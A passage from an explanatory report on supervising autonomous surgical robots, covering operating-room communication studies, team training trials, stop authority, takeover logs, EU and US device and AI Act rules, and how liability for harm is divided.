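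The team also hears the surgeon less clearly, because the console's loudspeakers can muffle speech. In studies that Clanahan and Awad review, some assistants fitted the wrong instrument, and some surgeons grew frustrated at having to repeat themselves, which led to conflict. Staff at the bedside often lost concentration during long operations. In *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective*, a survey of 152 surgeons, 32% said that robotic surgery had reduced their awareness of what was happening around them. Experienced surgeons reported this less often.

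For *Speech communication interference in the robotic operating room*, Sutkin, Steele and Brommelsiek (2024) watched 78 robotic operations and counted 687 occasions on which something interfered with speech, or 8.8 per operation. Two thirds happened because someone was busy with another task, and about one in ten because of loud equipment. Nearly all the interference delayed the operation, and some led to near misses. Surgeons coped by leaning out of the console to repeat the message or by asking someone to pass it on.

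About a fifth of these failures, or 1.7 per operation, came at a critical moment. With an autonomous robot, a spoken warning could easily arrive too late. Someone who had to shout "stop" twice could use up most of the three seconds available with the kidney robot.

Poor communication seems to go with worse operations. Schiff, Tsafrir and colleagues (2016), in *Quality of Communication in Robotic Surgery and Surgical Outcomes*, asked teams to rate communication after each of 40 gynaecological operations. When the rating was worse by one standard deviation, a typical difference between operations, patients lost 51 millilitres more blood and surgery took 31 minutes longer. The researchers adjusted for the patient's weight and other sources of difficulty. But because the teams gave their ratings afterwards, a long and bloody operation may have made communication seem worse than it was.

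The robot also gives the rest of the team more to do. In *Impact of operating room technology on intra-operative nurses' workload and job satisfaction*, which includes 28 questionnaires, nurses reported more mental effort and time pressure in robotic surgery than in keyhole or open surgery. Adding a technical specialist does not necessarily reduce their workload. In *Physical and mental stress assessment during robotic-arm assisted total knee arthroplasty*, technicians found their workload acceptable in 83% of operations, surgeons in 70% and scrub staff in only 20%. Scrub staff had to calibrate the robot's arm, cover it with sterile drapes and prepare extra instruments. They may be too busy to look for problems, even though they are close enough to the patient to notice them early.

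Hospitals have been slow to prepare staff for these changes. Catchpole, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Human Factors Integration in Robotic Surgery*, argue that when hospitals introduced robots, they trained the surgeon at the console but gave much less attention to the skills of everyone else, the layout of the room and the organisation around it.

All this evidence concerns robots steered by a surgeon, and how much of it applies to autonomous ones depends on where the supervising surgeon sits. A surgeon who watches the robot on an ordinary screen beside the table can see the team and hear the monitor, so autonomy could reduce the surgeon's isolation. But a surgeon who stays at a closed console, ready to take over, would be just as cut off as before. The team would also lose the surgeon as a source of information about the next move, so a robot that chooses its own steps has to display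 or announce them.

### How another person could help

A supervisor or engineer could notice an error that the others have missed. Suppose a supervising surgeon would catch 80% of a robot's wrong cuts. If a second person were equally good and their mistakes were independent, the two together would catch 96%. A second person could also make it more normal to stop an operation. An engineer whose job includes questioning the robot's behaviour has a reason to speak up when a junior nurse may hesitate to interrupt the surgeon.

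Nobody seems to have tested either benefit by comparing robotic operations with and without such a person. In the kidney experiment, one supervisor rejected bad plans, but nobody measured whether a second would have caught more. The Australian representative who warned surgeons against misusing a plate was a helpful outsider, but interviews cannot show how often this happens.

Research on non-technical skills, such as leadership, communication and awareness of the situation, provides indirect evidence. Trained observers usually rate these skills. According to Nyein and colleagues, teams that talked about risks before they became problems scored higher, and other studies linked better skills to fewer near misses. The first finding is partly circular because the scores include communication. The link with near misses is more useful, but it concerns how a team behaves, not how many people are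 in the room.

### How another person could make things worse

People tend to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In an operating room, the surgeon may assume that the engineer is watching the software, while the engineer assumes that the surgeon would notice a wrong cut. The nurses may assume that the two experts know what they are doing.

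If two supervisors each relax because the other is there, this could cancel the benefit of the second person. If each caught only 55% of wrong cuts instead of 80%, together they would catch about 80%, the same as one attentive supervisor. If they relaxed further, the patient would be worse off than with one.

The calculation also assumes that the two make mistakes independently, which isn't true if both rely on the same faulty information, as everyone did with the misread label in Berlin. A second person is therefore most useful when they check something different. For example, the surgeon could watch the tissue while the engineer watches the robot's arms and its estimate of its own uncertainty.

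Nobody seems to have measured diffusion of responsibility around surgical robots. It may be why some bedside staff lose concentration during long operations, but boredom would explain this equally well. Complacency about a reliable machine differs from diffusion of responsibility because it affects even people working alone. Someone with both a reliable robot and an expert colleague would have both reasons to relax.

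Staff may also rely on the expert, as some surgeons and former representatives have described. Nobody seems to have tested the same staff before and after a representative stopped attending.

Faults may also go unreported, because if an engineer clears one within a minute, the operation continues and nobody feels that an incident has occurred. The gap between hospitals' own counts and the US database shows that many faults are never reported, but not whether an engineer's presence makes reporting more or less likely. A clinical engineer who normally records every repair might report more than a nurse would. A representative might report less to the hospital, particularly if the fault makes the product look bad.

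The presence of an engineer could therefore help or harm the same team. An engineer with a defined job is likely to help, while one who stands at the back in case something happens could make the others less careful. A hospital could test this in a simulator by having the robot make a wrong cut without an alarm and comparing how soon teams stop it with and without the engineer. It could also compare teams in which each person has a specific thing to watch with teams in which nobody does.

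### Checklists and team training

The best-known attempt to change safety culture around a surgical robot produced no measurable effect. Zullo and colleagues gave the questionnaire to gynaecology staff before and after the hospital introduced a computerised checklist for robotic operations. Of 32 eligible staff, 20 completed it. The researchers excluded six because they could not match their before and after answers, which apparently left 14 people to compare.

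Before the checklist, 48% of responses on teamwork, 47% on safety and 32% on management were positive. The researchers found no differences afterwards. A comparison of 14 people would reliably detect only a large change, about 0.8 standard deviations, so this result does not show that the checklist failed. Zullo and colleagues suggest that the weak response may reflect a lack of support among staff. If so, the hospital already had a poor safety culture, which a checklist can hardly fix if staff do not believe in it. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery*, a review from October 2026, similarly warns that staff may ignore checklists.

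Training has produced more encouraging results. In *Rethinking Surgical Safety*, Cohen, Kanji and colleagues studied the "RAS Olympics", a robotic-assisted surgery (RAS) competition at a large teaching hospital. Participants looked for safety hazards, solved problems with the robot, found their way around a crowded room, fetched instruments and prepared the room for the next patient. According to MUSC Health's *Serious fun* (2023), the designers wanted busy teams to enjoy the training because they believed people learn little from training they dislike.

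Observers counted flow disruptions in 56 robotic operations, some before the competition and some after it. Among the later operations, those with staff who had taken part had significantly fewer disruptions than those with staff who had not. The difference was largest for the more serious disruptions and while the surgeon was at the console.

Comparing operations from the same period is a strength, because a general improvement at the hospital would have affected every group. But as far as the published summary indicates, the researchers did not assign staff to the competition at random, so the participants may have been more skilled or motivated from the start. The three groups averaged fewer than 20 operations each. Participants also practiced some of the tasks that the observers later watched, such as fetching instruments, so the competition is good training for those tasks but weak evidence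 that nurses had become more willing to challenge a surgeon.

Clanahan and Awad cite studies in which joint training for surgeons and nurses shortened docking and operations and reduced costs. One study reviewed in *What do nurses experience in communication when assisting in robotic surgery* suggests that a dedicated team whose members understand their roles may have fewer interruptions and less stress. Faster work is a useful sign that people know their jobs, but a team can also be fast because nobody stops to ask questions.

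A much larger trial should have provided better evidence. Alfred and colleagues planned to observe 680 robotic operations at four US hospitals and introduce three changes: teamwork training, task design and workspace design. The training would consist of classes and coaching in the operating room. Task design would standardise jobs such as docking and changing instruments, and workspace design would rearrange the room so that, for instance, the surgeon and the team could see each other.

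After measuring normal practice, each hospital would introduce the changes in a different order, over four periods of eight months:

| Hospital | First period | Second period | Third period | Fourth period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical University of South Carolina | Teamwork | Teamwork, tasks | All three | All three |
| Cedars-Sinai Medical Center | Tasks | Tasks, workspace | Tasks, workspace | All three |
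| Marina del Rey Hospital | Workspace | Workspace | Workspace, teamwork | All three |
| Ventura County Medical Center | No change | No change | All three | All three |

The different orders would help the researchers separate the effect of each change from a general trend. They would count disruptions, rate teamwork, time the operations, collect incident reports and give staff the safety questionnaire once in each period. But with only four hospitals, a new manager or a staff shortage at one of them could be mistaken for an effect of the training.

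The results of the full trial do not seem to have been published. The researchers had observed 65 operations when the COVID-19 pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and by October they had resumed at only two of the hospitals. The trial's funder, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists July 2023 as the project's end date. Members of the group have published smaller studies, including the one on the RAS Olympics. Another, *Room Size Influences Flow in Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Kanji, Cohen and colleagues, 2021), examined how room size affected disruptions in 56 operations at two hospitals.

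Even complete results would not settle whether to add an engineer or a second surgeon, because the trial changed how existing teams worked. The closest it came to adding a person was coaching by specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and each other. Complete results would still have shown whether a hospital can improve its answers to the safety questionnaire by improving teamwork around a robot, which is still unknown.

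### Authority to stop

A hospital can start by telling everyone in the room that they may stop an autonomous robot without asking permission. It should also name one person, normally the supervising surgeon, to decide whether to restart the robot. If stopping the robot required the same authority as restarting it, a nurse might hesitate to stop it for fear of having to justify the whole decision.

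The evidence for this rule is indirect. Sutkin and colleagues' observations suggest that spoken instructions are unreliable, so the robot needs stop buttons that the bedside assistant, the anaesthetist and the engineer can each reach. Clanahan and Awad recommend closed-loop communication, in which the listener repeats the message back. This improves information transfer in other medical settings, but they found no study of it in robotic surgery. Waiting for a reply would waste time in an emergency, so staff should press the button before saying what they have seen.

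Staff also need to know when to press the stop button. In *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety and Patient Safety Attitudes Among Operating Room Professionals*, 109 of 155 staff were unfamiliar with the specific uses of artificial intelligence in surgery. A nurse who does not know how the robot normally behaves may doubt that anything is wrong. The hospital could therefore teach staff to press the button when they see one of a few signs that require no knowledge of software, such as an arm touching the patient's body, blood covering the camera or a movement that nobody has approved.

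The hospital should expect and accept some unnecessary stops. If managers or surgeons criticise the first nurse who stops a robot that was working properly, the next nurse will probably wait longer before stopping one.

### Agreed conversion points

An agreed point for converting to open surgery, which the Freeman team lacked, would give a nurse or anaesthetist something specific to say. "We have reached the 90 minutes we agreed" is easier to say to a senior surgeon than "I think you should stop."

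Keenan and colleagues recommend checklists that cover docking, instruments and the steps for an emergency conversion, but Clanahan and Awad note that researchers still need to show whether robotic checklists work in routine operations. No study seems to have compared teams that set a conversion point with teams that did not.

A team could review the conversion point at a planned pause during the operation. In *No signs of check-list fatigue*, Timm-Holzer, Tschan and colleagues (2023) studied surgical teams that already held a briefing before operating. After they introduced a second, short briefing during surgery, called StOP?, the quality of the first one improved, rather than declining as it might have if staff had tired of briefings. This was a before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the improvement. For an autonomous robot, the natural time for the pause is just before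 a cut that the surgeon cannot undo, when the robot should be waiting for approval anyway.

### Fault drills that include the engineer

The evidence is better for drills than for the other measures, at least for emergencies with steered robots. In the simulated cardiac arrests described earlier, practice almost halved the time to the first chest compression. Clanahan and Awad cite further studies in which training improved undocking times, teamwork and the performance of critical steps. These results all come from simulations, and emergencies are too rare for a single hospital to show that drills save lives.

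Clanahan and Awad's hospital in St Louis uses a chart that gives each person a separate lane, so several people can act at once. If the patient bleeds heavily, the surgeon and bedside assistant try to control the bleeding with the robot's instruments. Meanwhile, the circulating nurse alerts the front desk and the nurse in charge, and the anaesthetist checks that the patient has suitable lines for a blood transfusion. The hospital tested the chart in its simulation centre before using it to train larger groups.

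One version of the chart covers bleeding and another covers cardiac arrest. Clanahan and Awad suggest that hospitals could use the same approach for technical faults, which would need a lane for the engineer. When the robot stops, the engineer could read the error message, say whether a restart is likely to work and track the time. If the agreed time limit passes, the engineer would say so and stop working on the robot so that the bedside assistant could reach the patient.

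No published drill seems to have tested an engineer in this role. A hospital should run some drills with the engineer in the room, some with the engineer on call and some with no engineer available. The drills should also include a fault that triggers no alarm, since a team that has practised responding only to frozen arms may not notice when a robot that appears to be working normally is cutting the wrong duct.

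### A log of every takeover

The hospital should record every time someone stops the robot, takes over from it or rejects its plan, even if the patient was never in danger. Each entry should give the robot's software version, the step it was performing, who intervened and why, and what the surgeon then found. The log should also include operations in which nobody intervened, because otherwise the hospital cannot calculate how often people intervene.

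*Robotic Surgical Administrative Readiness*, a conceptual paper by George (2026), describes a hypothetical hospital with a skilled surgical team whose robot misidentifies tissue. The hospital has no record of who approved the use of that function, no way to separate the surgeon's error from the software's and no route for telling the manufacturer's engineers. Few real hospitals have had any reason to keep such approval records for robots that a surgeon steers.

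A drop in takeovers would be hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital has 12 in its first 200 autonomous operations and four in the next 200. The robot may have improved, or the supervisors may be watching less closely. To find out, the hospital could have a second surgeon review a random sample of recordings from operations in which nobody intervened. If the reviewer found wrong movements that the supervisor had let pass, the drop would be a warning that supervision may have weakened.

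The log could also provide the missing evidence on who should be present if it recorded who was in the room. Researchers would need about 750 operations with an engineer and 750 without to have a good chance of noticing that an engineer's presence doubled the share of operations with a reported fault from 3% to 6%. Hospitals would therefore have to combine their logs. Keenan and colleagues call for registries of adverse events in robotic surgery, and a shared registry could also record takeovers.

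### Reports that reach the hospital

Companies filed almost all the reports in the US and Australian studies of robot faults. Manufacturers need to know about faults because usually only they can correct the software. But if a nurse tells only the manufacturer's representative, the hospital may not learn that the same fault has occurred in three of its operating rooms. The hospital would also have to rely on the manufacturer's account of whether the machine or the surgeon was to blame.

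It would be better for staff to report to the hospital first, through the system they use for other incidents. The clinical engineer would save the robot's records before anyone cleared the fault or updated the software, and then send a copy of the report to the manufacturer. The representative could add technical details but should not decide whether the event counts as an incident. No study seems to have tested whether this route produces more reports or safer operations. The reasons for it are the known gaps in the databases and the representative's interest in the product.

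Someone also has to act on the reports. George recommends a committee with clinical, technical, financial, legal and executive members to decide which autonomous functions surgeons may use for which operations, and who must approve a software update that changes the robot's behaviour. George warns that if a hospital doesn't assign these decisions to anyone, the manufacturer's representatives will tend to make them.

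The evidence for such committees is limited. According to published accounts cited by George, a committee at Henry Ford Health System in the United States led to better use of the robots and less dependence on the manufacturer, but neither is a measure of patient safety. A committee that meets every few months would be too slow to deal with a dangerous fault, so the hospital should let the clinical engineer take a robot out of use immediately and have the committee review the decision afterwards.

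## What does the law require, and who answers for harm?

No device law in the United States or the European Union seems to require a surgeon or an engineer in the room when a robot operates by itself. Device law mostly binds manufacturers, who must build robots that people can supervise and must explain how to supervise them. The hospital largely decides who attends, within its country's rules for doctors. If a patient is harmed, a court divides the blame, mainly by asking who was careless and whether the robot was defective.

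Courts have decided few cases about robots that act by themselves. In the closest case, a German woman suffered nerve damage after a hip replacement with ROBODOC, a robot that mills bone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2006 that surgeons may use a new method but must tell the patient that it could carry unknown risks. It rejected her claim because her surgeons had warned her about nerve damage, a known risk of hip replacement. ROBODOC followed a fixed plan, so the court did not have to decide who answers for a choice that software makes during an operation.

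### US clearance and labelling

In the United States, a manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell a surgical robot for a stated purpose. The robot's label must give that purpose, along with instructions and warnings, but it can leave a lot open, as ROBODOC's does. In 2008 the FDA cleared ROBODOC for hip replacement on the understanding that its cutting tool carries out the surgical plan "under the direction of the surgeon".

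A surgeon who starts the milling and leaves to see patients in a clinic is clearly not directing it. But the phrase leaves unclear whether the surgeon must stand within reach of the stop button or may watch on a screen in the next room, and whether the surgeon may direct a second robot at the same time. It also does not mention an engineer.

The general US rule for prescription devices, which include surgical robots, is similarly broad. It covers devices that are safe only under the supervision of a practitioner licensed to direct their use. This rules out unsupervised operations but not remote supervision.

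The FDA was more specific about the AquaBeam, the water jet that removes prostate tissue. No equivalent device was on sale, so the FDA created a new legal category with its own conditions. One condition, which also applies to later products in the category, is that the manufacturer must train physicians, including in how to override or stop the removal of tissue. A robot that chooses its own next step would probably also need a new category, and the FDA could then require, for example, a pause before every irreversible cut.

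The FDA has less power over what happens after the sale. US law prevents it from interfering with a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient. The FDA can require instructions that call for a surgeon at the table, and a surgeon who ignored them would give the patient's lawyer strong evidence of carelessness.

Payment rules can be more direct about who must be present. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, pays a senior surgeon for a trainee's operation only if the senior surgeon is present for the critical parts and immediately available for the rest. It seems to have no such rule for robots, but similar wording could work.

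### European device rules and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks through design first, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and training. An instruction to "watch the robot carefully" therefore cannot replace a safer design. The device's instructions must also list any special training or qualifications that the user or other people need. A manufacturer could use them to require a trained engineer at each operation, but the regulation does not oblige it to.

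The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds two duties on supervision. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

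Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The proctors at the Freeman Hospital would not have met this requirement, because they had no authority to take over. The hospital must also keep any automatic system records it controls for at least six months, and stop using the system if it seems dangerous.

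Neither article specifies where the overseer must be. A surgeon in another building might comply if the video feed, the stop control and the network were good enough. But a hospital that assigned one surgeon to three robots, each able to make a serious mistake within three seconds, would struggle to argue that the oversight was effective.

The Act may not cover every autonomous robot. Its definition of artificial intelligence excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it would cover a robot like SRT-H, which learned from demonstrations, but might not cover a simple bone-milling program. The 2026 amendments also exclude software that serves only convenience or efficiency, but not software whose failure would endanger health, such as a program that decides where to cut.

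### When the AI Act applies

Hospitals do not yet have to meet the oversight duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the date on which Articles 14 and 26 apply to medical devices but did not change their wording. The earlier date was 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

| Date | Effect on surgical robots that use artificial intelligence |
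|---|---|
| Already in force | Manufacturers and hospitals must support their staff in learning about the systems they use |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where device law already gives equal protection |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 apply to new models |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply too |

A model already on sale before August 2028 is exempt from the duties unless its manufacturer significantly changes the design. The exemption covers every unit of the model, so a private hospital could buy a new one in 2029 without having to meet either article. The amendment refers only to "public authorities", so it is less clear whether the 2030 deadline covers every public hospital.

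The Commission's power to remove overlaps with device law extends to Article 14 but not to Article 26, so the manufacturer's duty could shrink while the hospital's stayed the same.

Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Manufacturers therefore have no official standard to follow when they design human oversight.

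Both duties may also disappear for medical devices before they take effect. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed reforming device law to reduce the burden on manufacturers, according to a summary by the European Parliament (2025). The reform would move medical devices to a different list in the AI Act, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission adopted a separate act applying them. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly to products on that list, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them.

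The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform in early December 2026, Pharmazeutische Zeitung reported in *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The committee kept most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from testing products, but the concern is reasonable because device law does not require hospitals to give overseers authority as explicitly as the AI Act does. A progress report by the Council of the EU from the first half of 2026 expected the Parliament to vote in early 2027, so the outcome is still open.

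### Technical standards on stopping

IEC 80601-2-77 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for surgical robots. It covers the safety and essential performance of the equipment, not hospital staffing. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard's definition of a robotic surgical instrument as an invasive device that robotically assisted equipment is meant to manipulate.

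It builds on IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, which sets conditions for emergency stops. The operator must be able to reach the control easily and trigger it with a single action. Stopping must not create a new hazard, and the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately releases it. The manufacturer may rely on an emergency stop only if the operator is close enough and can respond quickly enough to prevent the harm.

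The supervisor of the kidney-tumour robot has about three seconds to stop a bad cut, so a manufacturer could hardly argue that a stop button alone made such a robot safe. The manufacturer would also have to slow the needle or make the robot pause before cutting. A stop button that halted the arm while the needle still carried current would be hard to reconcile with the rule against new hazards.

The four questions about who generates, selects, executes and monitors an action come from IEC TR 60601-4-1, the IEC's report on degrees of autonomy. The report is guidance and contains no requirements. It is still useful to regulators, because a manufacturer that names the surgeon as the monitor can expect them to ask how the surgeon is supposed to notice a mistake.

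Standards are usually voluntary, but a manufacturer that departs from one has to show that its own solution is equally safe. Standards therefore influence the design of features such as the stop button much more than they influence who is present during surgery.

### Which rules can put someone in the room

| Kind of rule | Example | A surgeon in the room? | An engineer in the room? |
|---|---|---|---|
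| Duty on the manufacturer | FDA clearance, Article 14 | Only through the instructions | Only through the instructions |
| Duty on the hospital | Article 26, payment rules | Possible, if a government or insurer writes it in | Possible, in the same way |
| Rule for doctors | Brazil's 2022 resolution | Yes, for telesurgery | No |
| Professional guideline | The 2025 telesurgery conference | Recommended for the critical parts of high-risk operations | No, but on-site support is part of the briefing |

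The Brazilian resolution comes closest to a binding rule on presence. It also makes the hospital's technical director responsible for ensuring that the surgeon and any instructor are competent, as Trindade and colleagues explain. The director must also ensure that the record of the operation names everyone on the team. This could matter for autonomous robots too, since a court cannot judge a representative's advice if nobody recorded that the representative was there.

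A professional guideline binds nobody directly, but judges often look to guidelines when deciding what a careful surgeon or hospital would have done. The 2025 conference's list for the briefing before an operation includes checking that an on-site biomedical engineer is available. A hospital that skipped this check and then could not restart its robot would have to justify the omission.

The hospital is in the best position to require both people to be present. It can make a guideline compulsory for its own staff, and its purchase contract can oblige the manufacturer to send an engineer to the first 30 operations. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose standard terms for such contracts, called "Robo-Terms". These are modelled on Incoterms, the trade terms that specify whether the buyer or the seller bears the risk at each stage of a delivery. A similar list could specify who must install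 updates, train new staff and attend when the robot fails. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so it would not stop an injured patient from suing any of them.

### How blame is divided

Brazilian law illustrates how liability is usually divided. According to Trindade and colleagues, a patient who sues the surgeon has to prove carelessness or a lack of skill. If the surgeon is at fault and works for the hospital, the hospital is liable too. The manufacturer is liable for a defective robot, or for inadequate information about its risks, even if it was not careless. The hospital can share that liability because the law treats it as part of the supply chain. The hospital is also liable for nurses' mistakes in setting up the robot and for failing to train staff.

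The EU is moving in a similar direction on defective products. A 2024 directive treats software as a product, so patients can claim for a defect without proving the manufacturer was careless. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine in the United States, a patient may be unable to recover damages from a manufacturer for failure to warn if the company adequately warned the doctor about the device's risks. But in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the maker of the da Vinci robot also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it. This makes sense because the hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot.

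Legal claims so far concern robots that surgeons steer, and surgeons and hospitals usually win. Keenan and colleagues describe 61 US malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021. In the second half of that period, 77.8% of verdicts favoured the defence. Negligent surgery was the most common allegation. Plaintiffs also alleged a lack of informed consent in 31.1% of cases, sometimes because the patient did not know how inexperienced the surgeon was with the robot.

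A jury can divide fault among several parties. In one case, a woman died of sepsis after her surgical team missed a bowel leak following a robotic removal of her womb. The jury awarded $1.2 million and assigned 40% of the fault to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital. In another case, a claim that a surgeon injured a blood vessel during a kidney operation and failed to convert to open surgery settled for about $1.5 million. A supervising surgeon who let a failing robot continue could face a similar allegation.

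Device representatives rarely appear in these accounts, but their employer can be liable for what they do at work. In *Medtronic v. Malander* (2013), an Indiana appeals court let a family continue its claim that Medtronic had taken on a duty of care when its staff gave technical advice during a heart-device operation. The court did not decide that the advice was wrong, but the case suggests that a company cannot escape every such claim by arguing that the surgeon had the final say.

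In much of continental Europe, a doctor can also face prosecution. In *Who is Liable for the Mistake in Treatment*, Vuletić and Koprivčić (2023), a criminal lawyer and a surgeon from Croatia, explain that Germany and Austria treat serious medical errors as bodily injury or negligent homicide, while Croatia and Slovenia have a specific offence of negligent treatment. They describe the supervisor of an autonomous robot as solely responsible for decisions. Criminal liability is harsher than civil liability because a conviction cannot be passed on to a hospital's insurer.

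### A cut artery after a representative's advice

Suppose a robot is removing a gallbladder. It stops and displays an uncertainty warning along with its next planned cut. The supervising surgeon hesitates. The company's representative says the warning appears often and that it is safe to continue. The surgeon approves the cut, and two seconds later the robot severs an artery that supplies the liver. The surgeon opens the abdomen and saves the patient, who needs months of treatment.

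The surgeon made the final decision, so the patient would almost certainly sue the surgeon. But the outcome would depend on facts that the bare story leaves out:

| Party | Stronger case against it | Weaker case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | The artery was visible in the path of the cut | The display showed a safe cut and the robot then left no time to stop it |
| Manufacturer, for the robot | The software mistook the artery for the duct | The surgeon skipped a check that the instructions clearly required |
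| Manufacturer, for the representative | The representative gave an opinion on whether the cut was safe | The representative only explained the message and told the surgeon to check the anatomy |
| Hospital | It had not trained the surgeon, or knew of similar errors | It had trained the surgeon and had no earlier warning |

The representative's remark went beyond explaining the product, which is the limit that professional bodies set. It also undermines the manufacturer's best defence, because a company can't easily rely on having warned the surgeon if its own employee then advised the surgeon to ignore the warning.

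The remark does not excuse the surgeon, who could have looked again or finished by hand. A court would ask whether a careful surgeon would have relied on it. A surgeon can reasonably rely on a representative to identify a dirty lens, but not to identify an artery.

If a court sets damages at $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the manufacturer, 30% to the surgeon and 20% to the hospital, in some places each would pay only its own share, so the hospital would owe $200,000. In other places the patient could collect the full $1 million from the hospital, which would then have to recover $800,000 from the manufacturer and surgeon. The second system is better for the patient if one of the parties cannot pay, and it gives the hospital a strong reason to check the manufacturer's insurance before buying the robot.

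The patient would also need evidence. The robot's records could show what was on the screen and how long the surgeon looked at it, but probably not what the representative said. Without a sound recording or a nurse's note, the court could have to choose between the surgeon's account and the representative's.

### Whom the public would blame

*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022) surveyed 2,191 people in 78 countries throughout 2020 about whom they would hold most responsible when a patient came to harm. The survey described five situations, and respondents could choose the surgeon, the manufacturer, the hospital or someone else.

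| Situation | Who or what carried out the decisive step | Most often blamed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon steering a robot from another country cuts a major vessel | Surgeon | Surgeon at the controls | 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope misinforms the surgeon, who cuts a vessel | Surgeon | Manufacturer | 69.6% |
| A robot misplaces a spinal screw although the surgeon programmed it correctly | Robot | Manufacturer | 63.4% |
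| A robot replaces a hip as planned, but the patient's pain gets worse | Robot | Surgeon | 45.6% |
| A robot using a technique it invented cannot manage a complication | Robot | Manufacturer | 36.7% |

In the last situation, opinion was split, with 33.4% blaming the surgeon and 23.3% the hospital. The article concludes that people blame surgeons even when they had no part in the decisions. That is slightly overstated, because the surgeon in this situation had referred the patient for the robot's operation, although referring a patient is very different from causing the complication.

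The survey is weaker evidence about autonomy, because the situations differ in other ways. The spinal robot clearly malfunctioned, while the hip robot worked as intended. The share of respondents who blamed the manufacturer was 63% for the spinal robot and about 14% for the hip robot, even though the hip robot was more autonomous. People seem to have reacted at least as much to whether the robot had failed as to how autonomous it was.

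The spinal screw case most closely matches the position of a supervising surgeon today. About 24% of respondents blamed the surgeon, who had planned the operation correctly and was watching when the robot went wrong. Respondents were not told whether the surgeon had time to stop the robot, and knowing this might have changed many answers.

The respondents were also not a representative sample. The researchers recruited them through social networks and an online marketplace that paid $1 per response. Respondents who worked in healthcare were somewhat more likely to blame surgeons and less likely to blame manufacturers. The researchers asked for a single answer to each situation, although comments on 166 of the 10,955 answers suggested that more than one party could be to blame.

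### Shared liability

The 2025 telesurgery conference proposed in its second recommendation that all team members share liability for bad outcomes. It added that a remote surgeon may be liable for directing an operation even when someone else is controlling the instruments.

The jury approved this unanimously, but only 76% of the expert panel supported it, below the conference's threshold of 80%. Under the conference's method, a statement that fell short had to be dropped or reworded until it passed. Fong and colleagues do not explain why this one stayed, and they grade the evidence behind it as low. It is therefore better treated as a proposal that divided the experts than as a consensus.

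Shared responsibility gives a nurse or anaesthetist another reason to speak up, and means a surgeon can't dismiss their concerns as none of their business. But the conference's description of the team includes only the surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists, not the manufacturer, its representative or the hospital. Read literally, the recommendation would make a scrub nurse share liability for a software error while leaving out the company that wrote the software. It also could not override national law, under which a nurse who did nothing wrong would normally owe no damages.

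The part about directing an operation is more useful for autonomous robots. A supervising surgeon does not hold the instruments either, but chooses the operation, approves the plan and can stop the robot. It is fair for the surgeon to answer for these decisions.

### The surgeon who could not have intervened

Critics object that a human supervisor can become a "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the researcher Madeline Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human may absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology's reputation. The 2022 survey article cites a study of cars in which a human and a machine shared control. When both made a mistake, people blamed the human more.

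If the kidney robot's needle turned straight towards the tumour, a surgeon who reacted only slightly more slowly than the average driver taking over a self-driving car would be too late to stop it. Blaming that surgeon would punish them for a normal human reaction time and would not make the next operation any safer.

Defenders of the surgeon's responsibility reply that the surgeon could have prevented the harm by declining to use the robot, rejecting its plan or taking over by hand at any time. Vuletić and Koprivčić add that operations vary too much for fixed rules, so the final decision should stay with a human who can draw on experience. They describe surgeons in the Croatian war who tied off a wounded man's carotid artery instead of repairing it, against the textbook, because other badly injured patients were waiting. He survived without complications. A surgeon who expects to answer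 for the result also has a stronger reason to check each plan carefully.

This reply justifies blaming a surgeon for a careless approval, but not for failing to stop a sudden movement. The fairest test is whether a competent surgeon with the same display and time would have prevented the injury. If not, the blame belongs with whoever created the situation. That would be the manufacturer if the needle moved too fast to stop, or the hospital if it had told the surgeon to watch three robots at once. Either could have prevented the problem before the operation, while the surgeon had only seconds to react.

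Manufacturers might respond by asking surgeons to approve more steps, so that a surgeon has signed off on every cut. An approval should therefore count against the surgeon only if the screen showed what the surgeon needed to know. If the software drew the artery in the wrong place, for example, the surgeon approved a different cut from the one the robot made.
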